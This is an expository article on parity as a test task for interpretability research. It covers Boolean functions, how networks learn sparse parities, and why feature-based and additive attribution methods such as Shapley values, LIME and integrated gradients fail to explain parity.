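# Parity as a test task for interpretability, and why it resists explanation by features

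## What is parity, and what does it mean to explain a network by its features?

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or an even number of 1s. For example, 101 has even parity because it contains two 1s, and 111 has odd parity because it contains three. Engineers use parity to catch errors in stored and transmitted data, and in logic the two-bit case is called exclusive or (XOR). Parity is also a test case in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained model has learned and why it behaves as it does. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) contrasts this aim with ordinary evaluation, which is based only on a model's outputs. Much interpretability research explains a neural network by its "features", a word with several meanings, and parity is hard to explain this way.

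### Boolean functions, XOR and parity

A Boolean function takes a string of bits and returns one bit. O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions* gives examples from several fields, including the behaviour of an electronic circuit with one output and a voting rule for an election with two candidates. AND returns 1 if all its inputs are 1, OR if at least one is, and majority if more than half are. XOR takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Parity extends XOR to any number of bits, returning 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 otherwise. It can be computed by XORing the bits together one at a time, in any order. For 101, 1 XOR 0 = 1, then 1 XOR 1 = 0, so the parity is 0.

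The truth table for three bits lists every case, with majority alongside for comparison.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Number of 1s | Parity | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If we know only that x₁ is 1, we can guess that the majority is 1 and be right in three of the four remaining rows. Knowing x₁ doesn't help us guess the parity, which is 1 in two of those rows and 0 in the other two. Knowing x₂ as well doesn't help either, because the last bit still decides the answer. Changing any single bit in any row reverses the parity.

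Logic and computing write bits as 0 and 1. Mathematicians often write +1 for 0 and −1 for 1, because parity then becomes multiplication. Each 1 in the string contributes a factor of −1, so the product is negative when the number of 1s is odd. For example, the string 1, 0, 1 has two 1s, so its parity is 0. In the other notation it becomes −1, +1, −1, and the product is +1, which stands for 0. O'Donnell concedes that this encoding looks unnatural from the standpoint of logic, but if +1 stood for 1 instead, the product of two equal bits would stand for 1, which is the opposite of XOR. In the ±1 notation, every Boolean function can be written as a weighted sum of products of its input bits, called its Fourier expansion.

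In many experiments, only some of the input bits affect the parity. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) defines an (n,k)-parity as the product of k bits out of n, where the set S of relevant positions is fixed but hidden from the learner, and calls the problem sparse when k is much smaller than n. Suppose n = 6 and S = {1, 3, 4}. In the string 101101, positions 1, 3 and 4 hold three 1s, so the answer is 1. Changing bits 2, 5 and 6 makes no difference, but changing bit 3 leaves two 1s, so the answer becomes 0. If S were {1, 2, 3} instead, the answer for the original string would be 0.

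There are 20 ways to choose three positions from six. Merrill and colleagues use n = 40 and k = 3, which allows 9,880 possible sets, and give their network 1,000 random strings with the correct answers. An explanation of what such a network has learned must identify which bits belong to S and what the rule does with them, and a method can find the right bits without finding the rule.

### Neurons, layers and transformers

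A neural network is a function made of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and a layer between the input and the output is called a hidden layer. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs fit the training examples.

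A network with two hidden neurons can compute XOR. With bits written as 0 and 1, let A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and B = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and let the output be A + B. A is 1 on the string 10 and 0 on the other three strings, and B is 1 on 01 and 0 on the others, so the output is 1 exactly when the two bits differ. The network that Merrill and colleagues train also has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, but with 1,000 of them, and its output is the sign of their weighted sum.

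Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude use a larger design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors that run through the whole network are called the residual stream. In the standard design, each layer adds to the stream twice. First, an attention module carries information between token positions. Then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one hidden layer like the one above, transforms each position separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. If a position holds d numbers, its activations are a point in a d-dimensional activation space.

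Barez and colleagues show that the stream at any depth equals the starting vectors plus everything that the layers so far have added. This makes transformers convenient to analyze, since a researcher can inspect what each component added. However, the sum does not split the output into one part per input token, because each layer adds a nonlinear function of the stream before it, and a single term can therefore depend on many tokens jointly.

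### Three senses of "feature"

Researchers use the word "feature" inconsistently. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) count at least three uses: directions that a tool extracts from activations, active components on which the model's later computation depends, and properties of the data itself, such as "is a noun". In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that results are hard to compare because "feature", "circuit" and "mechanism" can refer to different quantities in different papers. For parity, it helps to sort features by where they are in the network, as input variables, neurons, or directions in activation space, all of which are present in the two-neuron XOR network.

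In machine-learning textbooks, a "feature" is usually an input variable, which for the XOR network means x₁ or x₂. The chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks*, for example, uses "input features" for the values that enter the network at the bottom. Attribution methods give each input variable a score intended to measure how much it contributed to one output. A saliency map for an image classifier uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. SHAP, a widely used method, bases its scores on Shapley values from game theory. For the XOR network on the string 10, an attribution would be two numbers, one for each bit. Barez and colleagues consider such scores useful for debugging and a first audit but insufficient to explain internal computation, and they note that different methods can explain the same prediction in substantially different ways.

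A neuron counts as a feature when its activation tracks something a person can describe. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron for "blue". Its activation is large whenever the word appears and close to zero otherwise, and when a researcher changes that activation, the model's output shifts towards or away from blue things. The explanation is a description in words, which for neuron A would be "x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0". Researchers now use language models to write these descriptions. Joshi and colleagues caution that a good description predicts when a feature is active on new text but does not confirm that the feature has a causal role in the model.

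Another problem with describing neurons is that many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes how this problem led researchers to turn from neurons to directions as units of explanation. A direction is a weighted combination of the coordinates of activation space, and the projection of an activation vector onto it measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present. In the XOR network, neither A nor B equals XOR, but A + B does, so XOR is a direction in the network's two-dimensional activation space.

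Inside an MLP, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which sets the neurons' axes apart from other directions. No operation singles out particular axes in the residual stream, so a feature there may lie along any direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that directions are the right units. The strong version is that every concept has such a direction, and the weak version is that only some do. Barez and colleagues cite counterexamples to the strong version and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings.

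Researchers find directions in two main ways. For a linear probe, they choose a property in advance, collect activations from inputs with and without it, and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, if a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them, α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a direction and each α is its strength on the current input. Joshi and colleagues accept the result as one sparse way to reconstruct the activations, but not as proof that the dictionary corresponds to a unique set of concepts.

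These dictionaries have more entries than the activation space has dimensions because many researchers believe that networks use superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by using directions that overlap instead of being perpendicular. Each neuron then takes part in several features, which would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

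### Circuits, and the trouble with parity

Scores, descriptions and dictionaries list features, but a circuit also records how the parts connect. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the network's computation, in which the nodes are components or features and the edges show how information flows between them. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that suffices for a whole capability, such as comparing two numbers, and judge the circuit by how well it recovers the model's performance on a dataset. Others trace how features combine to produce the output for one prompt. A common test is ablation, in which the researcher disables the circuit and checks whether the behaviour changes. Joshi and colleagues observe that a change shows that the circuit matters on the tested prompts, but that other parts of the model may matter too. In the XOR network, the circuit is the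 entire diagram, since both inputs feed both neurons and both neurons feed the output. In a network with 1,000 hidden neurons, the circuit may leave out much of the network.

One sentence explains parity completely: the output is 1 when an odd number of the bits in S are 1. That rule is enough to predict the output for every possible string. It is unclear whether methods that return features can find the rule, because it is not a list of separate contributions. In XOR, changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output if x₂ is 0 and lowers it if x₂ is 1, so x₁ has no fixed effect to list.

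The hidden layer turns XOR into a sum, A + B, but each term already depends on both bits. If every neuron detects one string, as A and B do, a full set of neuron descriptions is a list of the strings with odd parity. That list has two entries for two bits, four for three bits and 524,288 for twenty, while the rule still fits in one sentence. The direction A + B represents XOR without such a list, and a probe could find it. But labeling that direction "XOR" names the rule without explaining how the network computes it.

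## Why do researchers use parity as a test task?

Researchers tested neural networks on parity for decades before they used it to test explanations of those networks. It appealed to them for much the same reasons in both cases. Parity is easy to state and check, but examining the input bits one at a time reveals nothing about the answer.

### From the perceptron to sparse parity

The perceptron, an early neural network, computed a weighted sum of its inputs and returned 1 if the sum passed a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analyzed what such networks can compute, and parity was one of their main examples of a function they cannot compute. A single threshold unit cannot compute even XOR, which is parity on two bits. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train hidden neurons with backpropagation, which calculates how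 each weight affects the error. Their networks learned XOR and parity on longer inputs.

In *Backpropagation Can't Do Parity Generalisation* (1996), Thornton described parity as one of the best-established benchmarks for neural networks, but he thought their successes on it were misleading. A network that trains on every row of a truth table can succeed by memorizing it. Thornton therefore trained networks with 3 to 80 hidden neurons on 15 of the 16 four-bit strings and tested them on the remaining one. The networks fitted the training strings almost perfectly but did much worse than chance on the missing string. C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, got the missing string wrong whichever of the 16 strings was left out.

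According to Thornton, removing a string creates a false clue. Of the eight strings that start with 0, four have odd parity and four have even. Without 0000, there are four odd and only three even, so a 0 in the first position seems to predict an odd answer. The same is true of the other three positions, so the network gives the wrong answer for 0000.

He concluded that backpropagation shares at least one of the perceptron's limits. Later experiments don't support such a broad claim. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on sparse parities, with up to four relevant bits among 30. A run of 100,000 steps with 32 random strings per step covers at most 3.2 million of the roughly 1.07 billion possible strings, yet successful networks reached 100% accuracy on a fresh sample, so they had generalized. Much of the work since then has used sparse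 parities.

### What the task offers an experimenter

Nobody knows in advance what rule a language model has learned for a given behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation of that behaviour is correct. In sparse parity, the experimenter chooses the set S and the rule, so explanations can be checked against them. *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares the task to a light bulb wired to k of n switches, where flipping any of the k switches toggles the bulb regardless of the positions of the others. An explanation is wrong if it includes a switch that isn't wired to the bulb or omits one that is.

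The experimenter can also set the difficulty without making the rule longer, by changing the number of input bits and how many of them determine the parity. There are 435 ways to choose 2 bits from 30 and 27,405 ways to choose 4. With 100 bits, there are 161,700 ways to choose 3 and about 17 trillion ways to choose 10.

Finally, a nearly correct guess at S is no more accurate than chance. Suppose S = {1, 3, 4}. On uniformly random strings, the guess {1, 3} gives the right parity exactly when bit 4 is 0, which is half the time. The guess {1, 3, 5} is right when bits 4 and 5 agree, also half the time. The guess {7, 8, 9}, which contains none of the correct bits, is also right half the time. In the ±1 notation, if χ_S(x) is the product of the bits in S, then the average of χ_S(x)·χ_S′(x) over all strings is 1 if S′ = S and 0 otherwise. A learner therefore cannot use accuracy to tell which wrong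 guesses are close to S.

Other Boolean functions are easier to explain than parity. The table compares three functions of three uniformly random bits. A function is linearly separable if some weighted sum of the bits passes a threshold exactly when the output is 1.

| Function | Does one bit predict the output? | Do the bits interact? | Is it linearly separable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Yes. The output is never 1 if x₁ = 0, and is 1 in a quarter of cases if x₁ = 1. | Yes. Changing x₁ matters only if x₂ and x₃ are both 1. | Yes: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 2.5 |
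| Majority | Yes. The output is 1 in a quarter of cases if x₁ = 0, and in three quarters if x₁ = 1. | Yes. Changing x₁ matters only if x₂ and x₃ differ. | Yes: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 1.5 |
| Parity | No. The output is 1 in half of cases either way. | Yes. Changing x₁ always matters, but x₂ and x₃ decide in which direction. | No |

AND, majority and parity all involve interactions between bits, so interaction alone does not make parity difficult. In AND and majority, changing a bit from 0 to 1 can raise the output but never lower it, so the average effect over the other bits is positive. In parity, the same change raises the output for half the settings of the other bits and lowers it for the other half, so the average effect is zero.

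### Why parity is hard to learn

A few examples contain enough information to determine S. With n = 40 and k = 3 there are 9,880 candidate sets, and each example supplies a one-bit answer. Thirteen answers can distinguish at most 8,192 candidates, so a learner needs at least 14. Random examples are nearly that efficient, because a wrong set gives the right answer on each new example only half the time. After 20 examples, the chance that any wrong set still fits them all is below 1%. In general, the number of examples needed grows like k log n.

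Gaussian elimination can find S quickly from correctly answered examples. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to S and 0 if not. If the string 101101 has the answer 1, then s₁ + s₃ + s₄ + s₆ must be odd. Each example gives one such equation, and somewhat more than n of them are usually enough to solve for every sᵢ by adding and subtracting equations. The method fails when some answers are wrong, because adding a wrong equation to others makes them wrong too. Computer scientists believe that sparse parities are hard for any algorithm to learn from such noisy answers, and the security of several cryptographic schemes depends on this.

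Neural networks learn by gradient descent rather than by solving equations. Each training step estimates the gradient and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes, averaged over examples. In practice, researchers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates that average from a small random batch, so the estimate is noisy.

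Michael Kearns's statistical-query model describes learners that see only noisy averages. The argument that such learners struggle with parity has five steps, with bits and answers written as ±1:

1. The learner picks a function q(x, y) of a string and its answer, with values between −1 and 1, and asks for its average over all strings. It receives a number that may be off by as much as a tolerance τ.
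2. Since y is either +1 or −1, any such function has the form q(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x). The average of a(x) is the same for every S. Only the average of χ_S(x)·b(x) depends on S, and that is the Fourier coefficient of b for the set S.
3. The squares of all the Fourier coefficients of b add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² sets can therefore have a coefficient of size τ or more.
4. For every other set, the part of the average that depends on S is smaller than the permitted error. The learner may receive the same number for all of these sets, so one query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates.
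5. After T queries the learner has ruled out at most T/τ² candidates. To find S it needs T/τ² to be about as large as the number of sets of k bits.

For n = 40 and k = 3, a tolerance of 0.1 means that each query eliminates at most 100 of the 9,880 sets, so the learner needs about 99 queries. With a tolerance of 0.01, the bound no longer rules out success in a single query, but estimating an average that precisely takes on the order of 10,000 random examples. The learner can use fewer queries if it uses more examples, but it still has to search, and the work grows roughly as nᵏ. For 10 bits out of 100, there are 17 trillion candidate sets, although 44 answers would be enough in principle to tell them apart.

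Edelman and colleagues add network size and the probability of success to this tradeoff. A network with r weights makes r queries at once in each training step, and an experimenter can accept a lower probability of success δ. SGD fails on some parity whenever rT/(τ²δ) is at most half the number of candidate sets. An experimenter can get past this limit by using a larger network, more examples or more training steps, or by accepting a lower probability of success.

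This kind of worst-case bound can't explain why networks also fail on the parity of all n bits, a fixed function with no hidden set to find. The bound guarantees only that some set S is hard for each learner, and it allows an adversary to choose the errors in the averages. A bound that covers all algorithms can't explain the failure either, because an algorithm that simply outputs the parity of all the bits would succeed without learning.

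The explanation must therefore involve a particular kind of network and training. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) give one for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with random Gaussian noise at each step. Such a network can compute the parity of S exactly with |S| + 1 hidden neurons, so capacity is not the obstacle. They measure error on a scale where a network that always outputs zero scores 0 and one that computes parity exactly scores −1. They prove that for any fixed S that is large enough, the error almost certainly stays within e^(−|S|/18) of 0, unless the number of steps or some other setting grows exponentially with |S|.

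This happens because the gradient signal becomes vanishingly small when S is large. A ReLU neuron is active when a weighted sum of its inputs is positive, and the gradient depends on how strongly this activity correlates with parity. For random weights, the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−|S|/4), which is less than one in ten billion when S has 100 bits. Noise then dominates the gradient, and the weights change at random. When S has three bits, the bound is larger than 1 and rules out nothing, so the theorem is consistent with the many experiments in which networks learn small parities.

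### How networks learn sparse parities anyway

Barak and colleagues tested how close ordinary training comes to the statistical-query limit. They tried 15 configurations, including networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons and single neurons with a wave-shaped activation function. They combined these with n = 10, 20 or 30, k = 2, 3 or 4, and batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh random strings. Every configuration had at least one learning rate at which it solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 attempts. They also trained a simplified transformer, which needed batches of at least 16 strings and a different optimizer. On these small problems, the number of steps grew as a power of n, with a larger exponent for larger k, as expected from the bound. For larger n, the growth became steeper.

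In most configurations, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time, with almost no sign of improvement, and then jumped to 100%. Two results suggest that SGD was not simply trying weights at random until it found S. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million training runs succeeded near the start. The time to success also depended mostly on the initial weights, since runs with the same initial weights but different random strings finished at similar times.

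The weights changed steadily during the plateau, while the error was still flat. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest distance that any one weight had moved since the start of training, and found that it grew faster than random drift could explain. Accuracy jumped once the weights on the relevant bits had outgrown all the others. However, very wide networks with a polynomial activation function improved steadily, with no plateau.

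A small example shows where the signal comes from. Suppose there are five bits, S = {1, 2}, so that y = x₁x₂, and a single ReLU neuron has weights that all start at 1. If training rewards outputs that correlate with y, the first step changes each weight wᵢ in proportion to the average of y·xᵢ over all strings, counting strings that leave the neuron inactive as zero. For bit 1, y·x₁ = x₁x₂x₁ = x₂, because x₁² = 1. The neuron is active when most of the bits are +1, so x₂ is usually +1 on those strings, and the average is 3/16. For bit 3, y·x₃ = x₁x₂x₃, and the average is −1/16. One step therefore raises both relevant weights and lowers the three irrelevant ones by a third as much. Neither relevant bit predicts y on its own, but the gradient still separates the bits in S from the others because whether the neuron is active depends on all five bits.

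The same cancellation happens for larger sets. A relevant bit cancels out of the product, leaving k − 1 bits, while an irrelevant bit joins it, making k + 1. For small k, a majority-like threshold correlates more strongly with the shorter product. If k is odd, the neuron also needs a nonzero constant, because otherwise both correlations are zero. Barak and colleagues call the difference between the two correlations a Fourier gap. It shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples. Their proof that training then finds the full solution covers fewer cases than their experiments, because it requires even k, a special set of initial weights and batches of about nᵏ strings.

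Two experiments in the appendices of *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* narrow down the mechanism further. In one, a network with 100 hidden neurons learned a parity of 3 bits among 50 even when 49% of the training answers had been flipped at random, which makes it very unlikely that networks carry out Gaussian elimination. In the other, the neurons squared their inputs. One such layer can multiply only two bits together, and its average gradient is exactly zero when it is trained alone on a parity of four bits. When two squaring layers trained together, all ten runs of each task with up to four relevant bits among 30 succeeded within 20,000 steps, so the early layer could make progress only because of what the later layer did with its output.

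Width helps networks learn parity more when they reuse a small set of examples than when they receive new strings at every step. Barak and colleagues used new strings at every step and varied the hidden layer from one neuron to three million. Extra neurons prevented unusually slow runs but didn't speed up learning in proportion to their number, as they would in a random search, because an ordinary neuron could accumulate enough signal from the new data to pick out S. Edelman and colleagues used fixed sets of examples and found large benefits from width in roughly 200,000 training runs on parities of 3 or 4 bits among 100. When the set is small, most neurons can't separate the signal from noise, but a few happen to start with weights that make S easier to detect, and a wide network is more likely to contain some of them. Networks trained on small sets also often show grokking, which means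 they fit the training strings long before they generalize.

### Many parities at once

Performance on a single parity improves in a single jump. The average error of a large language model falls smoothly as the model grows, even though some abilities seem to appear abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a task called multitask sparse parity to show how both could be true. Each input has 500 control bits followed by 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and it determines which three task bits count toward the parity. The probability of the i-th task is proportional to i^(−1.4), so the most common task appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

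Michaud and colleagues trained networks with 10 to 500 hidden neurons on 500 tasks. The error on each task stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, generally earlier for more frequent tasks. Because the drops came at different times, the average error declined smoothly, close to a power law. They proposed that language models might likewise acquire many separate skills, each in a sudden step.

Their own measurements on language models support this only in part. They compared Pythia language models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of text. For some tokens the error dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. Predicting a typical token may draw on many skills, or the skills may not be so discrete. In multitask sparse parity each input needs just one skill by construction, so the task can't show which explanation is right.

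Later work uses the task as a standard model system. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) models it mathematically, and *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that how fast error falls depends partly on the optimizer's settings, which Michaud's theory leaves out. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) combines local parities into a hierarchy using NAND, the negation of AND. The error on individual tasks still drops sharply, but the transition in their weighted average is 22.6 times as broad as the typical individual transition. Researchers also still use single sparse parities. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) studies grokking on tasks that include the parity of 3 bits among 40, and reports that the networks' internal representations improve gradually before accuracy on new data jumps.

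### Are random bits too artificial?

Uniformly random bits are unlike text, images or almost anything else people train networks on. Natural inputs are correlated, and a single input usually carries some information about the answer. This objection matters because the difficulty of parity depends on the inputs as much as on the rule. Suppose S has three bits, and each is independently 1 only 10% of the time. If x₁ is 1, the parity is 1 whenever the other two bits agree, which is 82% of the time. If x₁ is 0, the parity is 1 only 18% of the time. One bit now predicts the answer well, although the rule hasn't changed. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks learn parities efficiently when the inputs are favourable in ways like this.

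Thornton had already met critics who dismissed parity as artificial. He replied with a task in which networks judged whether statements such as "person consumes heat" or "computer dislikes moisture" are likely. It looks like an ordinary learning problem, but no single word predicts the answer, and his networks did no better than chance on a statement they hadn't seen. However, if we replace the words with numbers, the answer is whether their sum is odd or even. Thornton showed that a parity rule can be disguised in everyday language, but he gave no evidence that such rules are common.

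Edelman and colleagues have a better reply, because they tested what they learned from parity on real data. Tables of real measurements often share three properties with sparse parity: each column has its own meaning, many columns are irrelevant, and small changes in the input can change the answer abruptly. Neural networks often do worse than decision-tree methods on such tables. Networks did better on parity when they were wide and when each hidden neuron started with only a few nonzero weights. On 16 tabular classification tasks, greater width nearly always helped and sparse starting weights sometimes did. Some of the resulting networks beat well-tuned random forests, a standard tree method. Edelman and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and the results are about training networks rather than explaining them.

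Parity's artificial inputs help researchers test explanations. On natural data, a method can pick out the right inputs merely because each of them correlates with the answer, and a researcher may mistake this for an understanding of the rule. Uniform random bits remove that possibility. But because the inputs are artificial, failing on parity shows only that a method can't be trusted to explain rules of this kind. It may still work well on models that rarely compute them. Barak and colleagues leave open how often tasks such as language processing contain subproblems that resemble parity.

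## Why do additive explanations fail on parity?

An additive explanation represents an output as a sum of contributions, one for each feature. Most attribution methods produce these explanations, with the input variables as features. For parity on uniformly random bits, no sum of this kind predicts the output better than a constant. The Fourier expansion shows why, and makes the scores of popular attribution methods easy to calculate by hand.

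### The Fourier expansion

With bits and outputs as ±1, the Fourier expansion of a Boolean function f is

f(x) = Σ f̂(T)·χ_T(x),

where T runs over all 2ⁿ subsets of the n input bits, χ_T(x) is the product of the bits in T (1 for the empty set), and the Fourier coefficient f̂(T) is the average of f(x)·χ_T(x) over all strings.

The majority of three bits, for example, is ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃. On the string 011, which becomes +1, −1, −1, this gives ½ − ½ − ½ − ½ = −1, which stands for 1. For any function with outputs ±1, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. In majority, the three single-bit terms contribute three quarters of this sum and the product of all three bits contributes the rest. The parity of S has only one term, χ_S, with a coefficient of 1.

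If a function g ignores at least one bit of S, say bit i, then for each setting of the other bits, g has the same value whether xᵢ is +1 or −1, but the parity changes sign. The two cases cancel, so the average of g(x)·χ_S(x) is zero. Parity on k bits is therefore uncorrelated with every function that uses fewer than k of those bits, however complicated the function is and whatever other bits it uses.

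An additive function has the form g(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ). If S has at least two bits, every term ignores some bit of S, so g as a whole is uncorrelated with the parity. Its average squared error is

average of (χ_S − g)² = 1 − 2·(average of χ_S·g) + average of g² = 1 + average of g².

The error is smallest when g is zero everywhere, so the best additive fit is a constant, 0 in the ±1 notation or ½ if the outputs are 0 and 1. For three-bit majority, the best additive fit is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), which accounts for three quarters of the variance and has the right sign on every string.

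This result applies to a single additive function used for all strings. Attribution methods are less constrained, because they explain one output at a time and can give the same bit a different score on each string.

### Shapley values when hidden bits are random

In game theory, Shapley values divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. When researchers use them to explain a model's output on a string x, the input variables are the players. A value function v(T) gives the model's expected output when only the bits in T have their values from x and the rest are random. The Shapley value of bit i is the average change in v when bit i is revealed, over all orders of revealing the bits:

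φᵢ = Σ [|T|!·(n − |T| − 1)!/n!]·[v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)].

The sum runs over all sets T that don't contain i. The fraction is the probability that a random order reveals exactly the bits in T before bit i.

If the hidden bits are uniformly random, the calculation for parity takes four steps:

1. While any bit of S is hidden, the outputs +1 and −1 are equally likely, so v(T) = 0.
2. Once all k bits of S are visible, v(T) = f(x).
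3. In each order, the whole change from 0 to f(x) therefore goes to whichever bit of S comes last.
4. Each bit of S comes last in 1/k of the orders, so its Shapley value is f(x)/k. Bits outside S get zero.

Suppose S = {1, 2, 3} and the string is 101. The product is +1, so each bit scores +1/3. Changing bit 1 gives 001, whose product is −1, so each bit now scores −1/3. Bits 2 and 3 are the same, but their scores change sign. The eight possible strings produce only two sets of scores, and anyone who knows S and the output could write down the scores without seeing the string.

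Majority is different because it has single-bit terms. With uniform hidden bits, the Shapley value divides each Fourier term equally among its bits, so bit i in a majority of three gets the score ½xᵢ − (1/6)x₁x₂x₃. The first term is always larger in magnitude than the second, so the score has the same sign as xᵢ. On 110, each 1 gets −2/3 and the 0 gets +1/3. The total is −1, which stands for 1, and the signs of the scores show which bits agree with that answer.

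### Shapley values with an all-zeros baseline

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, because the background distribution determines what it means for a variable to be absent. A researcher can set hidden bits to a fixed baseline, such as all zeros, instead of averaging over them. This changes the scores on parity considerably.

XOR outputs 0 on both the string 11 and the baseline 00. Starting from the baseline, revealing either bit raises the output to 1, and revealing the other returns it to 0. Each bit contributes +1 when it is revealed first and −1 when it is revealed second, so both have an average score of zero, even though changing either one would change the output. On 111, the first bit revealed contributes +1, the second −1 and the third +1. Each bit is equally likely to be revealed first, second or third, so each scores 1/3.

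More generally, if m of the bits in S are 1, each of those bits scores 1/m when m is odd and zero when m is even. Bits that are 0 always score zero, because revealing them changes nothing. On the input 100, bit 1 gets the entire score, so bits 2 and 3 look irrelevant even though they belong to S.

### Local linear fits

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a linear model to a network's outputs on altered copies of one input. It gives more weight to copies closer to the original and uses the fitted coefficients as the scores. We can see what such a fit finds on parity with a simplified version, which flips each bit of x independently with probability p and fits the ±1 output as a linear function of the zᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if bit i flipped and 0 otherwise. Because the flips are independent, the slope for bit i is the average output when it flips minus the average output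 when it doesn't.

Each flip of a bit in S multiplies the output by −1. Averaged over flipping and not flipping, one bit contributes a factor of (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, so the other k − 1 bits of S together contribute (1 − 2p)^(k−1). The average output is f(x)(1 − 2p)^(k−1) if bit i stays the same and the negative of that if it flips. The slope is therefore

−2f(x)(1 − 2p)^(k−1)

for every bit in S, and zero for every other bit.

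As p approaches zero, the slope approaches −2f(x), the effect of flipping one bit. At p = ½, the copies are uniformly random strings and the slope is zero when k ≥ 2, consistent with the Fourier argument. At p = 0.1, the slope is −1.28f(x) for k = 3 but only about −0.27f(x) for k = 10, even though flipping one bit reverses the output in both cases.

The fitted line is also inaccurate near the original string. For k = 3, p = 0.1 and f(x) = +1, it predicts about 0.90 with no flips, −0.38 with one and −1.66 with two. The true outputs are +1, −1 and +1. In this neighbourhood the fit accounts for 60% of the variance when k = 3 and less than 7% when k = 10, so a researcher who checks the fit would notice the problem, at least for larger k.

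This also explains why one bit predicted parity so well when each bit was 1 only 10% of the time. The simplified method would generate the same strings as altered copies of 000 with p = 0.1. The additive fit improves only because the inputs rarely differ much from 000.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient methods need a function that is defined between −1 and +1 as well as at those values. The product of the bits in S extends naturally to all real numbers. For i in S, its gradient with respect to xᵢ is the product of the other k − 1 bits, which equals f(x)·xᵢ on any string of ±1s. For example, with S = {1, 2, 3} and the string +1, −1, −1, the gradient is +1 for bit 1 and −1 for bits 2 and 3.

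The product f(x) is linear in each variable, so its gradient exactly predicts the effect of flipping any single bit. Flipping bit i in S changes xᵢ by −2xᵢ and the output by −2f(x). If two bits in S are flipped, adding the predictions gives a change of −4f(x), but the output doesn't change. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, which gives every bit in S the same value, f(x), and removes even the differences in sign between the gradient's entries.

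Integrated gradients scores bit i by averaging the gradient with respect to xᵢ along a straight line from a baseline b to the input x, then multiplying by xᵢ − bᵢ. If the baseline is the centre of the cube, where every coordinate is 0 in the ±1 notation, the gradient at a fraction α of the way is the product of the other bits' values there, α^(k−1)·f(x)·xᵢ. Averaging over α and multiplying by xᵢ gives each bit a score of f(x)/k, the same as the Shapley value with random hidden bits. If the baseline is the all-0 bit string, the scores match the Shapley values with that baseline. For example, for XOR on 11, the output rises from 0 to ½ along the path from 00 and then falls back to 0, so the gradients cancel and both bits score zero.

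A researcher who uses a vector of zeros as the baseline may therefore get either answer for the same rule and the same string, depending on how the bits are encoded. If the network's inputs are ±1, the vector is the centre of the cube, and both bits of 11 score ½. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the vector is the string 00, and both bits score zero.

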